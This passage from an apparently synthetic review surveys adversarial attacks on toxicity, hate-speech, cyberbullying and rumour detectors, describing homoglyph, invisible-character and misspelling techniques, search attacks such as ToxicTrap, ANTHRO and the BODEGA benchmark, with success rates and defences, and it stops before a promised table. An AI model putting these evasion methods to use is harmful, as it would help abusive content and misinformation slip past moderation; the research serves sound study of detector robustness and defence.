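Class balance also varied. About 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, compared with 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 83% of the Hatebase tweets. Character attacks succeeded about equally often on Wikipedia and Hatebase, even though a detector trained mostly on harmless comments might be easier to fool into labelling a toxic one harmless. Class balance alone therefore doesn't explain why Civil Comments was so easy to attack.

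A better explanation may be that the Civil Comments detectors were weaker to begin with. Their accuracy was about 95%, but a program that labelled every comment harmless would reach 92%. If the researchers attacked every toxic comment that each model caught, the published counts imply that each model caught about 10,100 of the roughly 14,400 in the test set, a recall of about 70% before any attack. The same calculation gives about 97% for Hatebase.

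A detector that misses three toxic comments in ten probably catches many of the others by a narrow margin, so a small edit can change the label. At DeepWordBug's success rates, recall under attack is less than 1% on Civil Comments and about 23% on Hatebase.

### Whether the altered texts kept their meaning

Asthana and colleagues also asked paid workers to rate 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale, with five workers per text. They counted the original label as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of the midpoint. By that standard, about 81% of the altered abuse texts and about 50% of the altered sentiment texts kept their label. For the three attacks that make only character edits, the figures were 83% and 55%.

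Counting only the attacks that leave a text's true label unchanged could reverse the conclusion that the tasks are about equally vulnerable. DeepWordBug fooled the model 79% of the time on both SST-2 and Wikipedia. If 58% of the altered SST-2 phrases and 84% of the altered Wikipedia comments kept their label, then 46% of its attacks on SST-2 both fooled the model and kept the label, compared with 66% on Wikipedia.

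That adjustment is probably too large. The workers rated only altered texts, so their ratings don't distinguish damage done by the attack from disagreement with the original labels. Many SST-2 phrases are fragments whose sentiment is unclear even when spelt correctly, and a neutral rating counted as a lost label. A few misspellings rarely turn praise into criticism. Li and colleagues included unaltered texts and found almost no loss.

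Still, readers may recognise a clumsily edited insult more easily than a clumsily edited mild opinion. To settle the question, researchers would need to show the same raters the original and altered versions of texts from both tasks.

### Random look-alikes on four tasks

VIPER first appeared in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, which compares four tasks, none of them sentiment analysis. VIPER replaces each character with the same probability, p, regardless of how important the word is. It chooses each replacement from up to 20 characters that resemble the original.

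The four tasks were predicting a word's pronunciation from its spelling, labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, grouping words into phrases, and detecting toxic comments. When VIPER replaced 10% of the characters, the pronunciation model lost 40% of its performance. Replacing 40% left the word-labelling models below 60% of their original score, and scores for phrase grouping fell even further. The toxicity detector lost 30% of its score only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters.

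The likely reason is that a toxicity detector gives one label to a whole comment, so it can still use any words that remain intact. A model that labels each word can't rely on the other words in the same way when an edit damages the word it has to label. Sentiment classifiers also label whole texts, so they have the same advantage on reviews.

The size of the difference is uncertain because each task had its own model and measure. The toxicity measure was AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls 30% from near 1 has lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

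VIPER altered both toxic and harmless comments, so AUC can also understate the attack's effect on a real filter. If the toxicity scores all fall by similar amounts, the order of the comments barely changes and AUC stays high, but a filter that blocks everything above a fixed score would let more toxic comments through.

In a separate analysis, replacing only 10% of the characters lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments and raised the score of 3.2% of non-toxic comments. A lower score doesn't always change the label, so 24.1% isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense.

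The effect of a random edit depends on how far a classifier's decision rests on a few words rather than on many weak signals. In 55% of the cases where the toxicity score fell, VIPER had happened to alter at least one of 20 offensive words that the researchers had listed by hand. The paper gives no matching figure for failed attacks, so the 55% doesn't show how much altering those words raised the chance of success. But it fits Li and colleagues' finding that TextBugger most often chose insults and obscenities in toxic comments, and words such as "awful" and "worst" in negative reviews.

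The best defence also depended on the task. Except on toxic comments, combining adversarial training with an input that encodes each character's shape generally worked better than a simple lookup, which replaces each unusual character with the most similar standard one. When the attack only added accents to letters, the lookup restored nearly all of the lost performance on every task.

### Imperceptible edits on five tasks

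In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested four types of edit that leave the text looking the same or almost the same on screen. One uses homoglyphs and another uses invisible characters. A third uses Unicode's control characters for right-to-left scripts to store letters in one order and display them in another. The fourth adds a character followed by a control character that deletes it from the display, but both remain in the text the model receives.

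A genetic algorithm chooses where to put the edits. It starts with many random versions of the text, keeps those that most degrade the model's predictions and combines them into new ones. It needs only black-box access to the model, and the researchers limit the number of edits it may make. When *Fact-Saboteurs* applied a similar search to automated fact-checking, the edits often fell on names and main verbs. The search can therefore find the words that matter in a new task without a list prepared by hand.

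Boucher and colleagues attacked eight models that translate text, detect toxicity, analyse sentiment, recognise names, or decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They found that a single edit could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and three edits could make most models useless. In one example, five deletion edits lowered the toxicity score of a mild insult from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, five zero-width spaces lowered a model's confidence that two sentences contradicted each other from 99.8% to 0.3%.

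The paper claims that the attacks reduced performance to near zero on all five tasks. This doesn't show that toxicity and sentiment models were equally vulnerable to each type of edit, and it neither confirms nor rules out press reports that invisible characters worked less well on those two tasks.

Even if the reports are right, the task may not be the cause. The models came from different companies, and some may have had cleaning code that removes invisible characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of attacks on commercial text services, lists 24 such characters that an attacker could use, so the code would have to cover many of them. A fair test would train the same model with the same cleaning code on each task and give the attacker the same number of edits.

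### Hate speech, rumours and extremist content

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of these studies, tests a defence against edits to characters, words and whole sentences. It covers hate speech, rumours and extremist content but has no sentiment dataset, so it can't show whether attacks are stronger or weaker on harmful content than on reviews.

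The defence uses LLaMA, an open language model, to paraphrase an incoming text several times. A group of detectors scores the original and the paraphrases, and another model sets the weight of each score. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of the text but is unlikely to reproduce the attacker's exact edits. Chai and colleagues report that this defence improved accuracy under attack on all three kinds of content.

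For the simplest version, with one detector and equal weights, they derive a minimum probability of a correct label:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

N is the number of paraphrases, σ² is the variance of the detector's scores, and δ is the distance between the average score and the threshold for calling a text harmful. More paraphrases raise the minimum, but the formula treats the errors in the scores as unrelated. If LLaMA misreads a misspelt word, it may repeat the mistake in every paraphrase, and adding more paraphrases would then help much less than the formula predicts.

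Chai and colleagues also collect results from earlier studies. Look-alike and zero-width characters cut one hate-speech model's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%, while DeepWordBug cut a spam detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82% to 44%. The experiments used different edits, models and measures, so the larger fall for hate speech is not evidence that it is easier to disguise than spam.

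## Toxic comments: misspellings made by machines and by people

Several research teams have tested character edits on Perspective, an online service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, developed it with a Google team for publishers and discussion sites. These sites can send high-scoring comments to a human moderator. In Perspective, a toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion.

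### Perspective's record

In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting sentences from the Perspective demonstration page and altered the offensive words by hand, repeating or swapping letters or adding dots or spaces (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). The average toxicity score fell from 85% to 14%. An alteration that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a list and reuse it. Random misspellings of the same words were less effective against Perspective. Nine hand-picked sentences can't establish a success rate, but they show that the weakness existed.

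Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, retested the same altered sentences on Perspective about a year later. The average score was now 72%, and only one sentence scored below 40%, the cutoff for being labelled unlikely to be toxic. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. But when the researchers removed the spaces from each sentence and added one friendly word, the average dropped to 34% and all nine sentences scored below 40%.

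Eight of those nine scores were 35% or 37%. Hosseini and colleagues had found that Perspective scored most misspelt or random words at about 34%, so it probably treated each run-together sentence as one unknown word. TextBugger's new edits still fooled Perspective in tests published that year. The update had handled the known examples much better than new ones.

*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) reports a larger test on 20,705 tweets. Its most recent references date from 2019, so the results probably describe the Perspective of that year. Perspective again gave high scores to the sentences from 2017. Swapping letters in the most toxic words moved 31% of the tweets out of its "toxic" band, which started at a score of 66%. Invisible characters moved 47%, homoglyphs 57%, and removing or replacing the spaces between words about 79%. Every edit had less effect on HateSonar, an open-source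 detector that uses logistic regression, with figures of 21% for swapped letters, 41% for invisible characters, 48% for homoglyphs and 48 to 67% for altered spaces.

These percentages differ from attack success rates in two ways. They count tweets that fell only to the middle band, "maybe toxic", which overstates the attacker's success. They also divide by all the tweets, including those Perspective never labelled toxic, which understates it. The paper's headline figure of 86.8% includes another 7% of tweets for which Perspective returned no score because it didn't recognise the language. Whether a missing score helps the person posting depends on what the site does with comments it can't score.

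In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe Jigsaw and Google's newer model, which reads bytes, so a misspelt or run-together word no longer becomes a single unknown token. They report that it outperformed strong alternatives in tests that included disguised but readable text, and that they had deployed it. The earlier figures therefore come from models that the public can no longer query.

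Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help customers move to another product, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers also use Perspective to measure toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise the updating of its models without version numbers or announcements, which makes it impossible to repeat old tests.

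### Six attacks on seven detectors

Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research. Five take whole words as input, and two take character n-grams, which are overlapping runs of one to five characters. They applied six simple attacks to the hateful texts, without checking the detector's output after each edit. The table gives the average F1 score on the hateful class, with the score after adversarial training in brackets.

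| Attack | Five word-based detectors | Two character-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Swap two letters inside each word | 0.30 (0.54) | 0.58 (0.71) |
| Replace letters with digits | 0.07 (0.61) | 0.60 (0.74) |
| Split words with a space | 0.23 (0.54) | 0.75 (0.71) |
| Remove all spaces | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.55 (0.76) |
| Add common English words | 0.32 (0.59) | 0.49 (0.70) |
| Add words typical of harmless texts | 0.25 (0.53) | 0.48 (0.67) |

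Removing the spaces turns a whole comment into one word that a word-based detector has never seen. Adversarial training can't help much, because every run-together comment is a different unknown word. Character-based detectors lose only the character sequences that include a space. Adding harmless words hurt these detectors most, although it kept every letter of the original comment.

Reading text character by character did not protect classifiers against the exhaustive search by Pruthi and colleagues. It probably helped here because Gröndahl and colleagues made their edits blind, and blind edits leave much of the evidence intact.

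The table can't show how much of the difference comes from the features alone, because the training data also differed. Both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments averaging 84 words, and the word-based ones on tweets averaging 20. When the researchers retrained the two-class designs on the same data, the designs performed about equally well on unaltered text, but the researchers didn't make that comparison in the attack tests.

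### Only one useful error

Toxicity detectors can depend heavily on single words, which gives an attacker an obvious place to make an edit. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to four friendly or neutral sentences, Perspective's scores rose from 2–6% to 68–85%. When Hosseini and colleagues negated their nine insulting sentences, mostly by adding "not", the average score was still 76%.

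The attacker also needs only one kind of error, a toxic comment labelled harmless. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding an insult to a polite comment makes it abusive, but an abusive comment stays abusive when polite words are added. Adding praise to a negative film review can make the review mixed, so the same method would often change the correct label.

Misspelling the abusive words may be enough to get a comment labelled harmless. One of the seven detectors had learnt to associate its unknown-word token with harmless text. It labelled 89% of a set of offensive but not hateful tweets non-hateful, and more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were unknown to it. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute that apparent success to the unknown words. For such a detector, misspelling an insult both removes evidence of abuse and adds evidence for the harmless label. A review classifier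 with balanced classes is less likely to treat unknown words as evidence for one class.

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, built this one-sided aim into an attack called ToxicTrap. For a detector that gives each comment a single label, the attack succeeds when:

F(x) ≠ b and F(x′) = b

Here x is the original comment, x′ is the edited one, F is the detector and b is the label "benign". If a detector distinguishes benign, offensive and hateful tweets, an edit that changes the label from hateful to offensive doesn't count as a successful attack.

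Other detectors assign several labels at once, such as insult, obscenity and threat. ToxicTrap then has to switch the benign label on and every toxic label off:

F_b(x) = 0, F_b(x′) = 1, and F_t(x′) = 0 for every toxic label t

To compare possible edits, the program subtracts each toxic label's score from 1 and adds the results to the benign score. Suppose a comment scores 0.05 for benign, 0.90 for insult, 0.70 for obscenity and 0.10 for threat. The total is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.35. After an edit, the scores are 0.55, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10, and the total rises to 2.45. The edit has helped, but the obscenity score is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the program continues.

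ToxicTrap succeeded on about 99% of comments against both a two-label and a multi-label detector, and on 72% of tweets against a three-class one. It needed about 50 queries per text. The extra conditions in the multi-label case made little difference, probably because one offensive word raises several toxic scores, so editing that word lowers them together.

These figures provide little evidence about character edits. Bespalov and colleagues call ToxicTrap's edits word-level, and the recommended version replaces a word with either one of similar meaning or a misspelling of itself. Using only words of similar meaning, the attack succeeded 97%, 96% and 67% of the time on the three detectors. Some replacements also removed the insult. One version of the attack, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, changed a term of abuse to "child". A misspelling is less likely to remove the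 insult, because readers can usually recognise the original word.

Adversarial training reduced ToxicTrap's success against the three-class detector from 72% to 11% without lowering F1 on clean text. Training on five other attacks reduced ToxicTrap's success to 6%, but the detector's average recall on clean text fell from 71% to 64%.

### An attack without any queries

ToxicTrap needs the detector's score after every attempt, but someone posting a comment may learn only whether it stayed up. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) designed an attack that doesn't query the detector. They trained a simple classifier on a public collection of 1.8 million rated comments and used the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity as a "toxic lexicon".

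The program then tries to alter every lexicon word in a comment. It chooses at random between scrambling the inner letters, replacing some letters with homoglyphs and substituting the most similarly spelt word in a vocabulary. A separate step copies harmless phrases from the comment to the end of it as distractors.

Together, these changes had a large effect for an attack that receives no feedback. They reduced BERT's recall on Wikipedia comments from 91% to 60%, an attack success rate of about 35%. The recall of a fastText-based model fell from 90% to 49%. On tweets, BERT's recall fell from 72% to 34%.

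Character edits accounted for most of the attack's effect. On Wikipedia comments, character edits alone reduced BERT's recall to 61%, whereas distractors alone left it at 88%. Added words were much more effective in earlier experiments by Gröndahl and colleagues, but those attacks added 10 to 50 words, and the detectors were older and simpler than BERT.

A lexicon of 50,000 words includes far more than insults. In the published examples, the program scrambles "needs" and "nothing", so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker disguised only the offensive terms.

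Ten people rated original and altered versions of 200 comments to check whether the comments still conveyed their tone. The original seemed more toxic in 14% of the pairs, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the alterations preserved tone, because each version had just two ratings and half of the comments weren't toxic, so they could not lose much toxicity.

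Kurita and colleagues then trained a denoising model to predict the original words after altering 70% of the words in the training text. The model uses both the characters of each word and the surrounding words, since a harmless word can also be a disguised swear word. The detector receives the denoising model's internal representation of the text, combined with ordinary fastText word vectors.

| Recall on Wikipedia comments | BERT | Denoising model | Both combined |
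|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 91% | 89% | not reported |
| Character edits only | 61% | 64% | not reported |
| Distractors only | 88% | 81% | not reported |
| Both attacks | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Both attacks, after adversarial training | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The denoising model handled character edits slightly better than BERT but distractors worse, so neither had an advantage under the full attack. Averaging their predictions raised recall to 73%, but the F1 scores imply that precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, fell from about 59% for BERT to 50% for the combination. Part of the gain therefore came from flagging more comments of every kind. After adversarial training, the combination had higher recall than BERT with no loss of precision.

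Adversarial training lowered BERT's precision on clean text from about 55% to 51%, again calculated from the F1 scores, while recall barely changed, from 91% to 90%. A moderator would have to deal with more false alarms even when nobody was attacking. Both defences were trained on the same kinds of edit that the test used, so they may do less well against other kinds.

### Cyberbullying in short and long texts

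Cyberbullying detectors look for repeated, targeted abuse, sometimes across a whole conversation. In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues attacked such detectors with homoglyphs and, separately, with words of similar meaning. The table averages success rates over the 21 combinations of model and text encoding with results for both attacks on every dataset.

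| Texts | Average length | Homoglyphs | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tweets | 13 words | 22% | 35% |
| Vine posts with comments | 412 words | 16% | 35% |
| Instagram posts with comments | 590 words | 8% | 23% |

Homoglyphs worked best on tweets. Juarez and colleagues suggest that a small change has more influence on a short, simple text, which fits the idea that a long conversation contains other evidence of bullying. But the datasets also differ in size, platform and labelling, so length isn't the only possible explanation. On Instagram and Vine, the attacker could also edit comments by several people, which a single bully can't do.

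The reported success rates for homoglyphs may be too low. Juarez and colleagues left out the LSTM because every altered word became an unknown token. They took this to mean that the attack didn't apply, but many character attacks defeat word-based models by turning words into unknown tokens. For a similar reason, they left CyberBERT, a version of BERT trained to detect bullying, out of the Instagram tests. They did test it on tweets and Vine, where homoglyphs succeeded only 10% and 8% of the time.

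The success rates also include harmless texts labelled as bullying, so they don't measure how much bullying would get past a moderator.

### Misspellings that people already use

People disguised and distorted words long before researchers wrote programs to do it. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 600,000 spelling variants from 18 million sentences, many from datasets of offensive text. Users repeated letters, added hyphens, capitalised part of a word to bring out a second meaning, or chose a spelling that sounded the same.

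The program ANTHRO finds variants of a word by sound. It keeps the word's first letters, drops the later vowels and converts the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound similar. It treats a character that resembles a letter as that letter. Two spellings match if they have the same code and differ by no more than a set number of character edits.

If ANTHRO keeps the first two letters and permits one edit, "boring" in a film review matches both "booring" and "b0ring", because each starts with "bo" (counting the zero as an o) and continues with the sounds of r, n and g. "Baring" is also one edit away and has the same consonants, but it doesn't match because it starts with "ba". It would match if ANTHRO kept only the first letter.

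Most machine-made misspellings don't occur in real comments. Le and colleagues generated variants of over 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million comments on news sites. They found 7.1% of TextBugger's variants, 0.27% of DeepWordBug's and 0.13% of VIPER's, compared with 55.7% of ANTHRO's. For five very common offensive words on Reddit, they found 52% of TextBugger's variants. ANTHRO did best, as expected, since it copies its spellings from people, but the low figures for the others show that tests with artificial typos are a poor guide to what moderators usually see.

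ANTHRO can also attack a detector by ranking the words by importance, as TextBugger does, then trying the collected variants of each one. The table shows success rates averaged over three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The only goal of all the attacks was to get harmful texts labelled harmless.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, after removing accents |
|---|---|---|---|
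| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 79% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% | 48% |
| VIPER | 7% | 100% | 10% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 85% |

VIPER relied on accented letters in this test. BERT's cleaning code strips the accents, but RoBERTa receives them unchanged. It failed almost every time until the researchers added the same cleaning step. Human misspellings share no single feature that a cleaning rule could remove. Readers also found that ANTHRO's texts preserved the meaning better than TextBugger's and looked more like human writing.

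Detectors trained on users' comments already recognise some of these spellings. Four of the 100 words most strongly associated with toxicity in Kurita and colleagues' lexicon are swear words with asterisks in place of letters. The classifier had learned these spellings from the comments.

But BERT and RoBERTa had also been trained on user comments before ANTHRO was used to attack them. Many variants are probably too rare for a detector to learn, and an attacker can search for the ones it missed. Kurita and colleagues add that the people who wrote the comments in their datasets faced no toxicity filter, so they had little reason to disguise their insults. Data collected once a filter is in place might contain more disguised words, but only from comments that somebody noticed and labelled.

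ANTHRO's success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users' misspellings get past a detector. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of such spellings, distinguishes a perturbation, meaning any altered text, from an adversarial text, which must also change the detector's output. Many people stretch or distort a word for emphasis, and the detector may still catch it. *NoisyHate* (Ye and Le, 2023) built a test set from misspellings that users had written and reports that they still caused errors in BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective, so training on user text hadn't solved the problem by then.

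Training on the collected variants helps. Le and colleagues report that BERT trained this way had 3 to 14% better precision than Perspective on human-written misspellings. No collection can be complete, because a user can create a new readable variant by repeating a letter. A cleaning step can shorten long runs of the same letter, as Kurita and colleagues did before testing their detectors, but it won't handle a new spelling based on sound or a pun.

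## Rumours: the BODEGA benchmark and the 2024 CheckThat! contest

A rumour, unlike an insult, may not be recognisable from its words. "The studio has cancelled the film" reads the same whether the studio announced it or someone made it up. Rumour detectors therefore use up to four kinds of evidence: the wording of the post, the replies, the way the post spreads, and outside sources that confirm or contradict it.

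A character edit can affect only some of this evidence. The author of a post can misspell any word in it and add replies from extra accounts, but can't edit other people's replies. Changing letters doesn't alter the record of who shared a post and when, unless the odd spelling discourages people from sharing it. The author can't rewrite an official statement either, but software has to match the claim with that statement, and an altered name can prevent the match. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (2024) lists one such task, in which teams verified rumours using evidence from authorities. The experiments below used detectors that read only the post and its replies.

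### How BODEGA tests a rumour detector

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that runs the same attacks on detectors for four tasks:

- **hyperpartisan news:** does an article come from a strongly biased outlet?
- **propaganda:** does a sentence use a technique such as flag-waving?
- **fact-checking:** do passages from Wikipedia support a claim or refute it?
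- **rumours:** does a Twitter thread start from a post without a credible source?

The rumour data cover six news events from 2013 to 2015. Experts labelled a core set of threads by the reliability of the first post's source, so a "rumour" in this dataset may be true. The dataset's creators then automatically added more threads whose text resembled the labelled ones, so a detector trained on the data may rely on wording.

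BODEGA joins the first post and its replies into one continuous text. These texts average 253 words, according to *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024* (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024). The 415 threads used for the attacks all concern the 2015 shooting at the magazine Charlie Hebdo, an event that doesn't appear in the training data.

Przybyła and colleagues trained four detectors for each task: a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions), BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model. Their F1 scores on rumours ranged from 0.62 for the BiLSTM to 0.76 for the smaller Gemma, so all four made many mistakes before any attack.

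The attacker sees the detector's confidence after every query, knows its general design and has its training data. BODEGA counts queries but does not limit them. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms reveal almost nothing about their moderation software, so these conditions favour the attacker.

### The BODEGA score

Each altered text receives a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = label change × meaning similarity × character similarity

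Label change is 1 if the detector's label flips and 0 if it doesn't. Meaning similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge how closely two sentences agree in meaning. For a long text, the program pairs each original sentence with its altered version and averages the results. Character similarity is:

1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

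For example, the post "Breaking: the studio has cancelled the film" has 43 characters. Deleting the "a" from "Breaking" gives an edit distance of 1 and a character similarity of 1 − 1/43, or 0.977. If this edit flips the label and BLEURT returns 0.80 (an invented value), the score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.977 = 0.78. Replacing "film" with "movie" instead takes five single-character changes and makes the text 44 characters long, so character similarity is 1 − 5/44, or 0.886. If that edit flips the label and BLEURT returns 0.90 (also invented), the score is 0.80. Either edit scores 0 if it doesn't flip the label.

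An attack's average includes these zeros, so an attack can average 0.25 by rarely succeeding with small changes to the text or by often succeeding with large ones. The success rates therefore need to be read separately.

### Hard to confuse, easy to evade

BODEGA measures success in two ways. The first counts any change of label, even if a credible thread becomes a "rumour" or the attack corrects the detector's mistake. The second starts only from misinformation that the detector has caught and measures how often the attack gets it labelled credible, which is the one error that helps a person spreading a rumour.

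The table compares DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces important words with other words that BERT predicts. The figures are averages over the four detectors, and the lengths come from Roadhouse and colleagues.

| Task | Average words | DeepWordBug, any label change | BERT-ATTACK, any label change | DeepWordBug, caught texts | BERT-ATTACK, caught texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
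| Hyperpartisan news | 605 | 33% | 90% | 27% | 85% |
| Propaganda | 21 | 26% | 72% | 51% | 84% |
| Fact-checking | 38 | 31% | 83% | 26% | 76% |
| Rumours | 253 | 19% | 62% | 53% | 89% |

When any label change counts as a success, rumours are the hardest task to attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest this is because each post in a thread carries its own signs of credibility, so an attacker would have to make many changes. But when the attacks started from rumours the detector had caught, both programs succeeded more often than on any other task.

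The apparent resistance therefore came from the other threads. Against BERT, DeepWordBug changed the label of 23% of all threads but 56% of the rumours BERT had caught, so its success rate on the rest must have been below 23%. This is probably because a misspelling can remove a sign of a rumour but seldom adds one. Only about a third of the threads in the dataset are rumours, so a detector with little evidence will probably label a thread credible.

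The next table covers caught rumours only. It gives each attack's success rate, with the average BODEGA score in brackets.

| Attack | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 91% (0.62) | 56% (0.39) | 35% (0.24) | 31% (0.21) |
| BERT-ATTACK (words) | 95% (0.43) | 69% (0.30) | 93% (0.41) | 100% (0.44) |
| TextFooler (words) | 96% (0.44) | 70% (0.31) | 86% (0.38) | 90% (0.40) |
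| PWWS (words) | 95% (0.44) | 75% (0.32) | 89% (0.40) | 88% (0.39) |
| Genetic (words) | 96% (0.44) | 79% (0.35) | 90% (0.41) | 93% (0.42) |
| SememePSO (words) | 67% (0.32) | 57% (0.27) | 53% (0.24) | 58% (0.26) |
| BAE (words) | 64% (0.27) | 44% (0.18) | 47% (0.19) | 53% (0.21) |

DeepWordBug had the best BODEGA score against the BiLSTM and BERT, although several word-level attacks fooled those detectors more often. Its altered threads had a meaning similarity of about 0.70, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for the word-level attacks. It also needed fairly few queries against BERT, at 174 per thread, while the genetic algorithm needed more than 2,200.

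DeepWordBug, which edits characters, succeeded less often against the larger Gemma than against BERT on all four tasks. Its success rate was 27% against BERT and 3% against Gemma on fact-checking, and 56% and 31% on rumours. The paper's best-known conclusion, that newer, larger language models are often more vulnerable than BERT, is based on the strongest attack in each case, which against Gemma always replaced words. The experiments don't show why character edits worked less well against Gemma, but its training data is far larger than BERT's and so probably contains more misspellings.

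Some of the successful word-level attacks also changed the thread's meaning. Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 best-scoring BERT-ATTACK examples for each task, all from attacks on the BiLSTM. In eight of the 20 rumour threads, the meaning changed so much that the original label might no longer apply, compared with five examples in fact-checking, one in hyperpartisan news and none in propaganda. Replies to a rumour often go off topic and don't repeat the claim, so changing one word in the first post can alter the meaning of the whole thread. A misspelling leaves the claim readable, although the researchers did not inspect DeepWordBug's examples.

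BODEGA has no sentiment task, so its results can't be compared directly with results on reviews. DeepWordBug's 56% success against BERT is lower than the 74 to 86% that Asthana and colleagues recorded on three sentiment datasets, but Asthana and colleagues used different models and a different query limit. Przybyła and colleagues also cite the original TextFooler experiments, in which a fake-news classifier resisted word replacement much better than sentiment classifiers did.

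### The 2024 contest

BODEGA became the basis of Task 6 of the CheckThat! lab, a contest also called InCrediblAE. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the six entries. The organisers added a fifth set of texts, tweets that might support false claims about COVID-19, and used three detectors. Teams had the BiLSTM and BERT from the start, but the third detector, a RoBERTa model, was kept secret until a week before the deadline. It had been adversarially trained on examples from BERT-ATTACK, which contain replaced words but not look-alike letters.

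The automatic ranking averaged the BODEGA scores over all 15 combinations of task and detector. OpenFact won with 0.75, followed by TextTrojaners with 0.71. Both replaced words. Roadhouse and colleagues came fifth with 0.38, and SINAI, which used only homoglyphs, came last with 0.35. DeepWordBug, included for reference, scored 0.27.

The rumour results follow, again with success rates first and BODEGA scores in brackets.

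| Entry | Main edits | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | words | 95% (0.84) | 78% (0.65) | 71% (0.55) |
| TextTrojaners | words | 100% (0.83) | 80% (0.59) | 87% (0.54) |
| TurQUaz | homoglyphs, split words | 67% (0.39) | 38% (0.22) | 28% (0.17) |
| Palöri | words | 71% (0.30) | 45% (0.18) | 47% (0.19) |
| Roadhouse and colleagues | homoglyphs | 28% (0.12) | 37% (0.15) | 35% (0.16) |
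| SINAI | homoglyphs | 17% (0.14) | 14% (0.12) | 10% (0.09) |
| DeepWordBug (reference) | visible edits | 24% (0.16) | 23% (0.16) | 18% (0.12) |

These percentages count label changes in either direction. The DeepWordBug results for the BiLSTM and BERT match the earlier BODEGA results on that measure, which were much lower than those for caught rumours alone. The homoglyph entries might therefore also do better on caught rumours, but the contest report doesn't separate the two directions.

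The winning methods needed many queries. TextTrojaners sent RoBERTa an average of more than 15,000 per thread, while SINAI sent about 150. A platform that limited repeated submissions would block TextTrojaners long before it affected SINAI.

Two later papers also describe attacks that search for new wording. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses BeamAttack, TextTrojaners' method. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) again uses BODEGA's four tasks and the same four kinds of detector.

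### An entry that combines importance with homoglyphs

Roadhouse and colleagues replace each word in turn with a mask symbol, measure how far the detector's score for the original label falls, and keep the words that cause the largest drops.

For the top word, the program creates up to 50 versions with randomly chosen letters replaced by homoglyphs. It tries the versions with the fewest replacements first and stops as soon as the label changes. If none works, it keeps the version that lowered the score most and moves on to the next word, so replacements can build up over a long thread.

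Against BERT, this attack changed the label of 37% of the rumour threads, compared with 14% for SINAI. It also changed more of the text. Its successful attacks had an average character similarity of 0.93, meaning about one character in 14 had changed, while SINAI's average rounded to 1.00. The heavier editing lowered meaning similarity to 0.42, and the BODEGA score was only 0.15.

Roadhouse and colleagues report a score of 0.17 for RoBERTa, close to the official 0.16. For the BiLSTM they report 0.28, but the official score is 0.12. The official success rate is 28%, so they may have copied the wrong column.

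The team also tried replacing letters only at the beginnings and ends of words. That version succeeded against BERT on 32% of rumour threads, so limiting replacements to those positions didn't help.

In one published thread, the program altered "breaking" for all three detectors and "news" for two of them. Roadhouse and colleagues conclude that "breaking" is an important word for detecting rumours. A single thread is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a detector that relies on a few stock phrases of urgent news. A few edits could easily mislead such a detector, and it would be unreliable even without an attacker, since reputable news organisations use the same phrases.

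### Scores, readers and clean-up

Human raters almost reversed the automatic ranking. For each team, they judged 100 successful attacks on the RoBERTa fact-checker. The last column below is the success rate multiplied by the share of altered texts that kept their meaning, which estimates how often an attack fooled the fact-checker while preserving the meaning.

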